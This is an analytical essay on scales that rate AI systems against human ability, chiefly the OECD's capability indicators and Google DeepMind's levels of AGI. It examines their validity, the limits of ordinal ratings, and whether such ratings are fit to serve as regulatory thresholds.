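# Scales that rate AI against human ability, and their use as regulatory thresholds

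## What human-equivalence scales are and what validating one means

A human-equivalence scale is an ordered set of levels that rates AI systems by how close they come to human ability. The best-known examples are the nine scales that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published in June 2025 in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. Each scale covers one ability and runs from level 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, for systems that can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's experts placed the best language models of November 2024, such as ChatGPT's GPT-4o, at level 3 for language and level 2 for metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking.

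The OECD judged that the models only just reached level 3 for language because they had wide knowledge and worked in many languages, but reasoned poorly and made up facts. In metacognition, it found that they could keep track of their own understanding and change their approach to a problem. But they struggled to take in unfamiliar information or evaluate their own knowledge, both of which level 3 requires.

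To be rated "level 3 for language" under the OECD's rule, a system must consistently and reliably have most aspects of the ability described at that level. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as an aspect and how many make "most". The OECD's chapter on method has a stricter rule, under which AI at a given level can do everything the scale describes up to that level, though the chapter allows that a particular system may lack some aspects. A borderline system such as GPT-4o could meet one rule but not the other.

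A further question is what would make such a rating fit to trigger a legal duty. Most current rules that single out powerful AI models use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation at which duties begin, because computation is fairly easy to count. But computation is only an indirect sign of what a model can do, so regulators also want measures of capability. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the EU AI Act already refers to benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

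### Four kinds of scale

The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types in a 1946 article in *Science*. According to Penn State's course text *Attribute Measurement Scales*, he wanted to help social scientists analyse things they cannot simply count. Most of the examples below come from a later table by Stevens, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*.

A nominal scale only distinguishes things. The numbers on football players' shirts identify the players but don't measure anything about them. An ordinal scale adds an order. Geologists grade minerals by which one scratches which, so a mineral of grade 7 is harder than one of grade 6, but the grades don't show how much harder, and the step from 6 to 7 may be far larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 3. On an interval scale the steps are equal. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30,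 but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one.

The type of scale limits the arithmetic that can be done with its values. Stevens allowed only the mode (the most common value) for nominal scales, the mode and median (the middle value) for ordinal scales, and the mean (the ordinary average) only for interval scales and above. Statisticians have argued about these rules ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), object that people who apply the scheme ignore criticisms as old as the scheme and decades of later work on data analysis. One can accept much of this and still distinguish the order of values from the distances between them. The OECD's levels are ordinal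 because they are verbal descriptions arranged by difficulty.

### Performance and ability

If a system answers 15 of 20 questions correctly, that score is its performance. People infer its ability from its performance, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives an example of each mistake: a student who passes by cheating, and a student who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. It adds that researchers who study language models guard almost exclusively against overestimating ability.

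A test can also understate a model's ability. Psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken about the world. A base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer such a test in the required format. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A score of zero would then reflect the answer format.

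Definitions of AI capability refer to more than a single score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a property that cannot be observed directly but that explains and predicts success across tasks. Harding and Sharadin, whose definition *Just aware enough* (2026) adopts, hold that a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". On either definition, saying that a system has an ability means predicting how it would do on tasks it has not yet been given. Equal scores also do not guarantee equal abilities, since two systems can both reach 99% on a test that is too easy to separate strong performers (*Evaluating AI Evaluation*, 2024).

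The further a conclusion goes beyond what was tested, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues consider two conclusions about a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The first, that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, goes only a little beyond the olympiad result, because the two sets of problems draw on overlapping techniques. The second is that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The olympiad result is weak evidence for this, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and metacognition. A level on a human-equivalence scale is a conclusion of the second kind.

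The words such scales use can also mislead readers. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, observes that people who read that a machine can "reason" expect it to perform like a person who reasons well, including in related abilities that nobody tested. AI often doesn't meet that expectation. The International AI Safety Report (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, records that leading systems reached gold-medal performance on olympiad questions in 2025 but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks.

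### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated ratings, or different raters, give the same result. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms every morning for someone who weighs 65 is reliable but inaccurate. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, traces unreliability to the choice of tasks, the occasion and the person who scores the answers. With a language model, the wording of the prompt is another source.

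Expert scorers can differ considerably even on fairly factual questions. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts used a common questionnaire to record what each of 445 language-model benchmarks measured, how its developers chose the tasks and how they scored the answers. Two reviewers independently completed the questionnaire for 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Deciding whether a system has "most aspects" of metacognition is presumably harder than deciding how a benchmark's questions were sampled.

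Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a rating. Messick describes two main threats to it, both of which concern the construct, the ability a test or scale is meant to measure. The first is that the test leaves out part of the construct. Bean and colleagues mention benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers. The second threat is that something other than the construct affects the score. Long, wordy questions make poor readers look bad at mathematics, and a familiar passage makes a reading test too easy for those who know it. For AI systems, strict answer formats can make scores too low, and test questions that appear in the training data can make them too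 high.

### Two accounts of what makes a measurement valid

Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, held that validity belongs to the meaning people give to test scores and the actions they base on them, rather than to the test itself. On this view, the question "is the OECD's language scale valid?" is incomplete until someone specifies what the ratings are supposed to mean and what they are for. Supporting an interpretation requires evidence about what the scores mean, and supporting a use also requires evidence that the scores are relevant to the purpose and do some good in the setting. Messick also called for an appraisal of consequences, including the values carried by labels such as "intelligence" and "creativity".

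Michael Kane turned this into a working procedure, set out in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The evaluator lists every inference that leads from the test responses to the conclusion, along with its assumptions, and then examines how plausible each one is. Messick recounts an earlier example of Kane's in which even a modest decision, using a test to place students in either remedial algebra or calculus, rested on seven assumptions that needed checking. For an AI rating, the chain might run from a benchmark result to the judgement that the result shows the ability in the level descriptor (the description of what a system must be able to do at that level), and then to the expectation that the ability will also appear in ordinary use. A legal duty would add another inference, from the ability to the risk that the law addresses.

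The psychologists Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden rejected most of this in *The concept of validity* (2004). They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid in this sense because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise. In *Validity and Truth*, they wrote that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that its scores measure that attribute. On their account, the OECD's rating is a valid measure of metacognition only if language models have metacognition and differences in it produce the differences in level, and how people use the rating does not affect its validity.

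The two accounts differ on cases where there is good evidence for a false belief. Chemists of the 18th century had strong evidence that they were measuring phlogiston, a substance they thought burning materials give off, but phlogiston does not exist. *Truth and evidence in validity theory*, a reply to Kane, uses this case to argue that Kane's theory seems to make those measurements valid, though the paper also suggests ways Kane could answer. "Metacognition in language models" could likewise turn out to be a name for several unrelated behaviours that happened to improve together.

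The philosopher Freiesleben criticizes both accounts. One objection to using Borsboom's account for AI is that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble it. Research into the internal workings of models might settle this one day, but so far it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Messick's and Kane's account mixes measurement with ethics and gives little help in working out what the construct is. Freiesleben prefers a 1955 proposal by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, in which a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations. Reasoning, for instance, is partly defined by its expected correlation with working memory and with success at continuing number sequences.

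Freiesleben concedes, however, that this proposal would benefit from Messick's and Kane's ideas for questions about the legal or ethical implications of scores. That concession is decisive for a scale that a law might use, because basing a legal duty on a rating is a use of that rating, and of these accounts only Messick's and Kane's addresses how scores are used. Borsboom's demand is still worth keeping as a check on whether there is anything to measure.

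### Kinds of evidence

Content evidence shows that the tasks or descriptors cover all the important parts of the ability. Convergent evidence shows that the rating rises and falls with other measures of the same ability. Predictive evidence shows that the rating predicts how a system will later perform outside the test. Consequential evidence shows the good and bad effects of people acting on the rating.

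Convergent evidence must be paired with what psychologists call discriminant evidence, which shows that the rating does not simply follow measures of something else. AI tests often fail this requirement. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews work by Ren and colleagues, who found that many widely used safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety.

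The OECD uses the term "validation" for a peer review in late 2024, in which 25 researchers assessed either the whole framework or single scales in their own field. In Messick's scheme, such expert judgement is the traditional source of content evidence, but it cannot show that the ratings agree with independent measures or predict anything. The OECD also relied on experts for the ratings of abilities that lack formal tests, such as creativity and social interaction, so for these abilities both the scale and the ratings rest largely on judgement.

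Benchmarks, where they exist, have weaknesses too. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Three uses of a rating

People can use a rating to inform the public, to compare systems or to trigger a rule. These uses differ in the consequences of a mistake and in how fine a distinction the rating must make. Kane argues that more ambitious claims need more support, and that evidence for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use based on it.

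Informing the public is the use that requires the least evidence. The OECD chose five levels mainly to make progress in AI understandable to people outside the field. It is useful for a reader to learn that the language models of 2024 wrote fluently but judged their own knowledge badly, even if a different panel would have put those models at level 2 for language. A scale used this way mostly needs good content evidence and a clear date, and a later edition can correct an error.

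Comparing systems also requires evidence that the gap between their ratings is larger than the difference that changing the rater or rerunning the test would produce. The systems must be tested under equal conditions, and convergent and discriminant evidence must show that they differ in the ability named and not, say, in how well they follow formatting instructions. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* already compares types of system. It puts language models at level 1 for problem solving, below older symbolic systems, which work by explicit rules, at level 2. In 2026 the OECD used the indicators in a measure of how exposed different occupations are to AI. On Kane's account, a new use like this needs new evidence, however good the case for the original ratings was.

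Using a scale in a rule requires the strongest evidence, because a single model's rating then determines whether a company has legal duties. The OECD's ratings describe the general state of the art, so a regulator would first need a way to rate individual models. Accuracy would matter most near the threshold. GPT-4o was at the lower edge of level 3 for language, where a small disagreement between experts is harmless in a report but could determine whether a duty applies if the legal threshold were level 3. The regulator would also need predictive evidence that systems above the threshold pose more of the regulated risk than systems below it, and consequential evidence about what developers do once a high rating costs them money.

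Messick's treatment of consequences helps separate complaints about policy from complaints about measurement. If a company takes on duties because its model really is as capable as its rating indicates, any complaint it has is about policy. If the model scored well only because its training data contained the test questions, the measurement is at fault. Kane goes further and holds that bad enough consequences can make a use unacceptable even when the interpretation of the scores is sound. The OECD comes close to proposing this third use. It describes the indicators as valuable for implementing the EU AI Act and as helping to clarify which levels of performance may raise ethical or safety concerns. A peer review of the scales' content is reasonable support for using them to inform the public, but a legal duty would require much stronger support.

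## How the main scales define and assign their levels

The OECD worked on its indicators for five years before releasing them as a beta version, to be revised after comments. More than 50 outside experts contributed. According to the OECD, 32 of them wrote the chapters of a companion technical report and another 25 reviewed the work. Seven of the nine scales cover language; problem solving; creativity; vision; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other two are for robots and cover manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence (the ability to pursue goals independently in a real environment).

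The OECD's scales measure abilities, whereas economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks. The OECD chose abilities because a modern economy has thousands of tasks, and a single task may need several abilities that AI has mastered to different degrees. The OECD's methods chapter, *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, adds that human abilities change little over time, so a scale that ends at human ability should stay useful as AI improves.

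Each scale combines several dimensions along which tasks become harder for AI, and each of its five descriptors covers all or most of these dimensions. The levels are supposed to differ in kind, so a system does not move up a level just by becoming gradually faster or more accurate. The experts used formal tests as evidence where these existed, and otherwise relied on competitions, analyses of individual systems and their own judgement.

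A rating is the highest level at which any AI performs robustly and reliably, so different kinds of system can set the rating on different scales. Creativity is rated level 3 because of AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in chess and other board games. Language models reached only level 2.

### Language

The language scale has six dimensions: the meaning a system can handle, the modalities it works in (such as text and speech), the number of languages it covers, and its abilities to use knowledge, to reason and to learn. The table paraphrases the OECD's full descriptors.

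| Level | Meaning | Knowledge and reasoning | Modalities and languages | Learning | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches or highlights keywords | None | Text input in one language | Only rules that people write | Keyword search on the web |
| 2 | Produces grammatical language | Knowledge from one body of text; basic problem solving | Two modalities; the languages with the most data | Updates may require a new design and retraining | Working out the grammar of a sentence |
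| 3 | Reliably understands and produces correct meanings | Knowledge from several bodies of text; some problem solving, logic and social reasoning | Most modalities; a variety of languages, even with modest training data | Fine-tuning (further training) and later adjustments | Scoring essays, classifying texts |
| 4 | Interprets context appropriately | Knowledge on the scale of the web; analysis of complex subjects | All modalities; very diverse languages, including some with little data | Continuous learning; major new versions without a major redesign | Dialogue |
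| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour | Up-to-the-minute knowledge and critical thinking in real-life settings | Any language, learned on the spot from little data | Lifelong, with no separate periods of retraining | Describing videos, structured reasoning |

Researchers sort their thousands of language tests into about 40 types of task. The OECD reviewed half of these types for its language scale. It warns that the typical tasks listed for each level match it only roughly, and that a task may move to another level when its developers make it harder. The tasks are therefore a poor guide to a system's rating. For example, the scale lists dialogue at level 4, but the OECD rated ChatGPT, which people use by conversing with it, at level 3.

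That borderline rating shows how the "most aspects" rule works. GPT-4o and similar models had broad knowledge, worked in several languages and modalities, and improved through fine-tuning. But the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* lists weak reasoning, hallucination (stating false information as fact) and an inability to learn as they went along among their weaknesses. The experts settled on level 3 because the models had most of the other aspects.

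The published descriptors do not fully support this reasoning. Level 3 requires only learning through fine-tuning and later adjustments, and continuous learning first appears at level 4, so a failure to learn dynamically should not count against a system at level 3. The reasoning requirement also depends on which version of the text a rater reads. The full descriptor requires "some forms" of problem solving, logic and social reasoning, whereas the abbreviated one in the overview requires "advanced logical and social reasoning ability". A model that handles short logic puzzles but fails to follow long arguments might pass under the full text and fail under the short one. The overview does not give the number of aspects or indicate that some matter more than others. Another panel could apply the same rule and arrive at level 2.

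### Problem solving

Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen wrote the problem-solving scale, which has four dimensions. Two of them, the type of solution a problem requires and the range of alternatives a system must consider, mattered most in the early decades of AI. Most of what remains difficult concerns the other two, which are the complexity of the expert knowledge involved and the work of turning a messy situation into a well-defined problem and interpreting the result.

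At level 1, the system solves a problem that someone has already stated in precise technical terms, such as equations or logical constraints. Examples include planning, scheduling, finding inconsistencies in data, and diagnosing a straightforward illness from structured test results.

Level 2 adds qualitative reasoning about space, time and change. A system can foresee several states that a situation might pass into and combine this with calculation, but the problem is still stated in the standard concepts of its field. At level 3 the problem is stated in everyday language, and the system must translate it into a structured model. The descriptor includes word problems like those in standardised tests for people, directly stated social and ethical problems, and reasoning about what other people believe and intend.

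From level 4, a system must interpret a complex social environment, identify what needs solving and develop an approach. A level 4 system can solve everyday common-sense problems and some professional ones in fields such as medicine, law and journalism. It can also build rapport with users and learn from experience. Level 5, which the OECD calls aspirational, covers unstructured problems that cut across several fields and affect one another. A system at this level would form long-term relationships, resolve conflicts and detect subtle problems such as bullying.

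The OECD rated AI at level 2 for problem solving in November 2024, on the grounds that symbolic systems outperform people in narrow areas such as logistics planning. These systems include planners, which search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and model checkers, which verify that a design can never enter a forbidden state. This justification is odd because the full scale lists planning and scheduling under level 1, and level 2 is distinguished by its mixture of qualitative and quantitative reasoning.

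Language models were harder to place. They could understand a problem stated in ordinary language, a level 3 capability, but the OECD's full scale places them closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle. The overview attributes this limitation to brittleness caused by hallucination. The experts thought this still applied to the preview version of o1, the OpenAI model released in late 2024 that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The OECD left later models of this kind, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, to the next edition.

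### Metacognition and critical thinking

José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen built the metacognition scale differently, with descriptors that describe what a task demands without referring to AI or people. The demand has three parts: how much the task requires the solver to assess their strategy and monitor progress, how accurately they must judge whether they know a fact or can solve a problem, and how hard it is to identify what information they have and what they still need.

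Level 1 tasks deal with familiar material, and nearly all the relevant information is available. It is easy either to answer with confidence or to recognise that one can't. In the OECD's example, a robot must cook vichyssoise, a cold leek and potato soup, for guests who cannot digest lactose. It has to work out whether it can replace the cream, get the ingredients and cook the soup with the tools in the kitchen, and say how long this will take.

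Level 2 tasks involve partly familiar material and some missing information, so they require informed guesses and measured confidence. For example, an assistant does a customer's weekly shopping on a limited budget, replaces out-of-stock products and asks the customer only when in doubt. Level 3 tasks require combining unfamiliar concepts with familiar ones and critically evaluating one's own knowledge. For example, a robot faces a door with a type of handle it has never seen and must look up how the handle works or experiment with it.

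Level 4 tasks are complex, ambiguous and in unfamiliar areas, and require active control of one's own thinking. For example, an assistant doing paperwork must determine whether it has every required attachment or needs to ask someone. Level 5 tasks involve trade-offs between goals, resources and skills, and the right choice may be to delegate the task, improve one's own abilities first or give up. In an example at this level, an assistant has to find a computer file whose name refers to "an eclipse or similar" and email it to someone named Jason. It must judge which names are similar enough, when to conclude that it can't find the file, and whether it has access to the email system.

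Without the labels, few readers would put these examples in the OECD's order. Finding and emailing the eclipse file sounds easier than cooking soup with a robot arm. The scale measures only the self-monitoring a task requires, not its physical difficulty, but it is not obvious that the eclipse file requires more of it than the paperwork.

A scale of tasks also needs an extra step before it can rate a system. Hernández-Orallo and Chen tested their scale on three benchmarks, which cover whether a model can tell what information it needs to answer a question, whether it can tell if a fact is knowable, and how it deals with conflicting evidence. They estimated the metacognitive demand of each question and compared it with language models' performance. They also used general benchmarks to contrast metacognitive performance with the ordinary difficulty of tasks. This is a first attempt at discriminant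 evidence. The OECD's reasons for its language and problem-solving ratings include no such evidence.

The overview restates the task descriptions as claims about AI systems. It describes level 2 systems as monitoring their own understanding and adjusting their approach accordingly. Success on a task that demands monitoring does not quite show that a system does this, because it might have succeeded by a shortcut. The OECD notes that genuine metacognition is hard to distinguish from rules of thumb, in people as well as in AI.

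The OECD's chapters differ slightly on how they rate language models. The overview puts the most advanced models at level 2, while the chapter with the full scales puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "generally" at levels 2 to 3, with basic critical thinking and basic confidence calibration (confidence that matches how often they are right). Both ratings can be right if the overview counts only the level that models reached consistently, but the OECD doesn't say that it chose the lower figure this way.

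### Weaknesses the OECD acknowledges

The OECD's scales differ on the level at which AI overcomes hallucination. The scale for knowledge, learning and memory puts this at level 5, and the language scale puts the critical thinking needed to prevent hallucination at the same level. But the metacognition scale requires critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3. The OECD attributes the difference to its experts' differing views on how hard the problem will be to fix, and says a future version may need to harmonise the scales. Until then, level 3 on one scale may be further off than level 3 on another.

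All nine ratings fall at levels 2 and 3, which the OECD indirectly attributes to its method. Its experts put the steps that AI had already taken on the lower levels and the remaining steps on the upper levels, so the frontier AI of late 2024 was bound to land in the middle. The ratings still show which steps the experts considered complete, but a rating halfway up the scale is not evidence that AI has covered half the distance to human ability. Experts drawing the same scale in 2020 or 2026 would probably have divided it differently.

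Evidence is also uneven. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, while experts had to judge some other abilities without formal tests. In many cases, good tests for the highest levels are still missing. The OECD expects many researchers to disagree with its ratings or with how it has distributed capabilities across the five levels. It lists issues to fix, including overlaps between abilities, the treatment of systems made up of several AI agents, and the human baselines, which are average people on some scales and experts on others.

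The OECD planned to develop a method for updating the ratings during 2025 and first update them in early 2026. It also planned an expert panel, modelled on a survey of economists at the University of Chicago, that would answer monthly questions about AI's abilities from 2026. A workshop in 2026 would identify levels that lack good tests, and work on new tests would begin in 2027.

As of December 2026, the OECD does not appear to have released the full version of the indicators, a protocol for updating them, or new ratings. The published ratings therefore still describe the systems of November 2024. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, on which readers were commenting in February 2026, still describes the indicators as a beta version and lists keeping them up to date as a priority for the year. In June 2026, the newest publication listed on the project's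 home page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, was the measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, dated 26 May. The OECD has published the technical report, which responds to early feedback and includes a draft scale for consciousness that the beta omits.

### Google DeepMind's levels

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind took another approach in "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks. The paper defines most of its levels by percentiles. A system at the 90th percentile of a group does better than 90% of its members.

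*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the thresholds. Level 1 is Emerging. A Competent system (level 2) reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system (level 3) the 90th, and a Virtuoso system (level 4) the 99th. A Superhuman system (level 5) outperforms everyone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) calls level 4 "Exceptional" but uses the same threshold.

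Morris and colleagues rate generality separately from performance. A narrow system does one task or a limited set, while a general one covers a wide range, including metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills. They rated Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as Virtuoso narrow systems. They considered the best language models of the time Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but no general system had yet reached Competent. They rate autonomy on a further set of levels, so a very capable system can be used as a mere tool. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) summarises these levels as running from tool to agent.

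The OECD objects that such definitions are abstract and hard to measure in practice, and singles out the Superhuman level, which requires a system to outperform "100% of humans" at every task. The criticism is strongest there, because nobody can test everyone. It is weaker for the 50th or 90th percentile, which researchers can estimate from a sample of people if there is a suitable test and agreement about who counts as skilled.

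DeepMind has since changed its approach. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Morris, present the 2023 levels as a series of stages and say it remains unclear how to tell how far AI is from matching human abilities. Their framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Creativity, which has its own OECD scale, is excluded because the quality of a creative work is so subjective that Burnell and colleagues doubt it can be isolated and measured objectively.

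In this procedure, evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private so that they cannot have appeared in the training data, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall level.

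The profile preserves information that a single level would lose. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty to struggle in at least some real-world situations, however well it does on the others. A system above the median on all ten would do at least as well as half the sample on each. They consider the 99th percentile for the top of the scale. Matching the best person in the sample would be a stronger test, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They thereby partly concede the OECD's objection to the old Superhuman level.

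Burnell and colleagues also recommend reporting an estimate of uncertainty with every score, because a system may give very different results when it repeats a task, the tasks may be poorly designed, and a test may fail to isolate the faculty it is meant to measure. They recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, since the way developers deploy a model affects what it can do. They accept that the same model can therefore appear more intelligent with better software around it.

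The framework lacks results, and the three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and consider existing benchmarks insufficient for reliable ratings. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which announced the framework, also launched a public competition to design tests for five of the abilities.

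### What each scale means by "human"

A system reaches the OECD's top level by reproducing every aspect of a human ability. DeepMind's frameworks instead rank a system against a distribution of people. The two approaches can rate the same system very differently. The OECD regards planning programs as superhuman in narrow areas but rates them at level 2 because they lack most of what human problem solving involves. In "Levels of AGI", a program that plans logistics better than everyone alive would be at level 5 in the narrow column. A system that handled every aspect of language as well as an average skilled adult would fit the OECD's general definition of level 5, but DeepMind would rate it only Competent, or level 2.

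The scales also respond to different kinds of progress. If a language model makes fewer mistakes on a reasoning test, it outscores more people and its percentile rises, but its OECD level changes only if the improvement gives it most of the aspects of the next level. A model that learned continuously from its conversations would have an ability that explicitly counts toward a higher level on the OECD's language scale, but its percentile would stay the same unless the test included tasks that depend on such learning.

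The meaning of "every aspect" varies across the OECD's scales. A level 5 vision system performs as well as human vision, while a level 5 robot handles objects as efficiently as a skilled person under strict time limits. For creativity, level 4 corresponds to the general population and level 5 to world-class creators. The language scale goes beyond any individual's ability, since nobody has web-scale knowledge or can pick up any language on the spot. The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, though no single person would meet it.

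A percentile depends on which people the system is compared with, and DeepMind has changed its comparison group. The 2023 levels use skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school. A system that writes computer programs better than 90% of that sample might still do worse than most professional programmers, so percentiles from the two frameworks are not interchangeable. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a third standard, the "well-educated adult", and adapts tests designed for people to ten areas of cognition. It scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% on a scale from 0 to 100%. These scores are not percentiles, so GPT-5's score does not mean that it outperforms 57% of people.

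A percentile also requires data from human test-takers, which the OECD doesn't need. Experts can compare a system with a written descriptor even if no person has taken a matching test, which helps explain how the OECD could rate nine abilities in 2024. Under the procedure of Burnell and colleagues, a system can't receive a metacognition score until a large, representative group of people has taken a sound test of metacognition.

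## What an ordinal rating can and cannot support

The OECD and DeepMind both number their levels, so a reader might average each system's levels across several abilities to compare two systems, or subtract last year's level from this year's to measure progress. Both calculations require every step on the scale to be the same size, which an ordinal scale does not establish.

### Averages depend on the labels

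The numbers on an ordinal scale record only an order, so any other numbers in the same order would work just as well. The OECD could have labelled its levels 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 without changing the descriptors. Any conclusion drawn from the ratings should therefore still hold after such a relabelling.

Suppose that system A has ratings of 2, 2 and 5 for three abilities, and system B has ratings of 3, 3 and 2.

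| | Ratings | Mean | Median | Relabelled ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2, 2, 5 | 3.0 | 2 | 2, 2, 7 | 3.67 | 2 |
| System B | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 | 3 | 5, 5, 2 | 4.0 | 5 |

A has the higher mean under the original labels, but B does under the new ones. The order changed only because the labels did. B has the higher median both times, because finding a median only requires putting the values in order.

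However, using the median also assumes that level 3 means the same thing on all three scales. The OECD's scales don't meet this condition, since its experts expected AI to overcome hallucination at level 3 on one scale and level 5 on another. If levels don't correspond across scales, we can relabel each scale separately. Adding 8 to every label on the first scale turns A's ratings into 10, 2 and 5, and B's into 11, 3 and 2. A's median is now 5 and B's is 3, so the order of the medians has changed too.

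If the scales do share their labels, some comparisons of means don't depend on which labels are chosen. With each system's levels sorted from lowest to highest, one system has the higher mean under any labels if its level is never lower than the other's in the same position and is higher in at least one. For example, a system with levels 2, 3 and 4 always has a higher mean than one with levels 2, 3 and 3. A and B do not meet this condition, because B has the higher middle level and A has the higher top level.

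Researchers often average ordinal data, such as answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and usually get sensible results. Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that common statistical methods cope fairly well with distorted scales. In a large survey, a clear difference between two averages normally means that people agree more with one statement than with the other, even if nobody can say how much more agreement a rise from 3.3 to 3.7 represents. This is little help with AI ratings, because a survey may average thousands of answers to one question, whereas an OECD profile has nine ratings for nine different abilities. With so few ratings, a single unusual one can change which system ranks first.

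An ordinal rating is enough to report that a system rose from level 2 to level 3, or to count the abilities for which it has reached level 3. But a rise of two levels in vision and one in language doesn't show that AI improved faster in vision. That comparison requires an interval scale, which can be relabelled only by moving the zero and changing the size of the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

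### Equal ratings for different abilities

The OECD's "most aspects" rule also allows systems with different capabilities to receive the same rating. Suppose a level has five aspects and a system needs at least three to reach it. A system with the first three and a system with the last three would both reach the level, but they would have only one aspect in common. Sixteen different combinations of aspects would earn the same rating.

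The OECD rated both GPT-4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o reached that level through its strong social memory, although it has no body, no sense of identity and little social perception. AIBO has a body and basic perception and identity, but is much worse at solving problems. A reader could not tell from the rating alone which of them was good at remembering past interactions.

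A higher-rated system may also lack abilities that a lower-rated one has. In the example with five aspects, a system with only the first three reaches the level, while a system with only the last two does not, even though it has two aspects that the first system lacks. Whether the higher-rated system is more capable overall depends on how much each aspect matters, and the OECD's rule assigns no weights.

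If the OECD required a system to meet every aspect of a level, all systems at that level would share the same minimum set of abilities. But a single weakness could then lower the rating of an otherwise strong system. GPT-4o would have missed level 3 for language because of its weak reasoning, and readers would have learned less about its strengths.

### Why one ladder may not fit several abilities

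A partial order ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Suppose we rank one system above another only if it is at least as high in every ability and higher in at least one. A system with levels 3, 3 and 4 then ranks above a system with levels 2, 3 and 4. But A and B from the table are unranked under this rule, because B leads in two abilities and A leads in the third. Ranking them would require judging how much the third ability matters compared with the other two, and the levels contain no information about that.

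Counting the abilities in which each system leads may not produce an overall winner, as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, three systems might have levels (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) in the same three abilities. The first then beats the second in two abilities, the second beats the third in two, and the third beats the first in two.

A single scale works well when abilities rise together, so that a system ahead in one is usually ahead in the others. Lewis notes that language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so one number can summarise much of their performance, although they have separate strengths in areas such as vision and coding. The same is true of people across different mental tests. But Lewis expects that a single number would summarise each group's results much less well if models took IQ tests and people took AI benchmarks. The OECD's ratings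 cover language models, planning programs, game-playing programs and robots, which differ from one another far more than language models do, so there is less reason to expect their abilities to rise together.

### The Guttman test of a ladder

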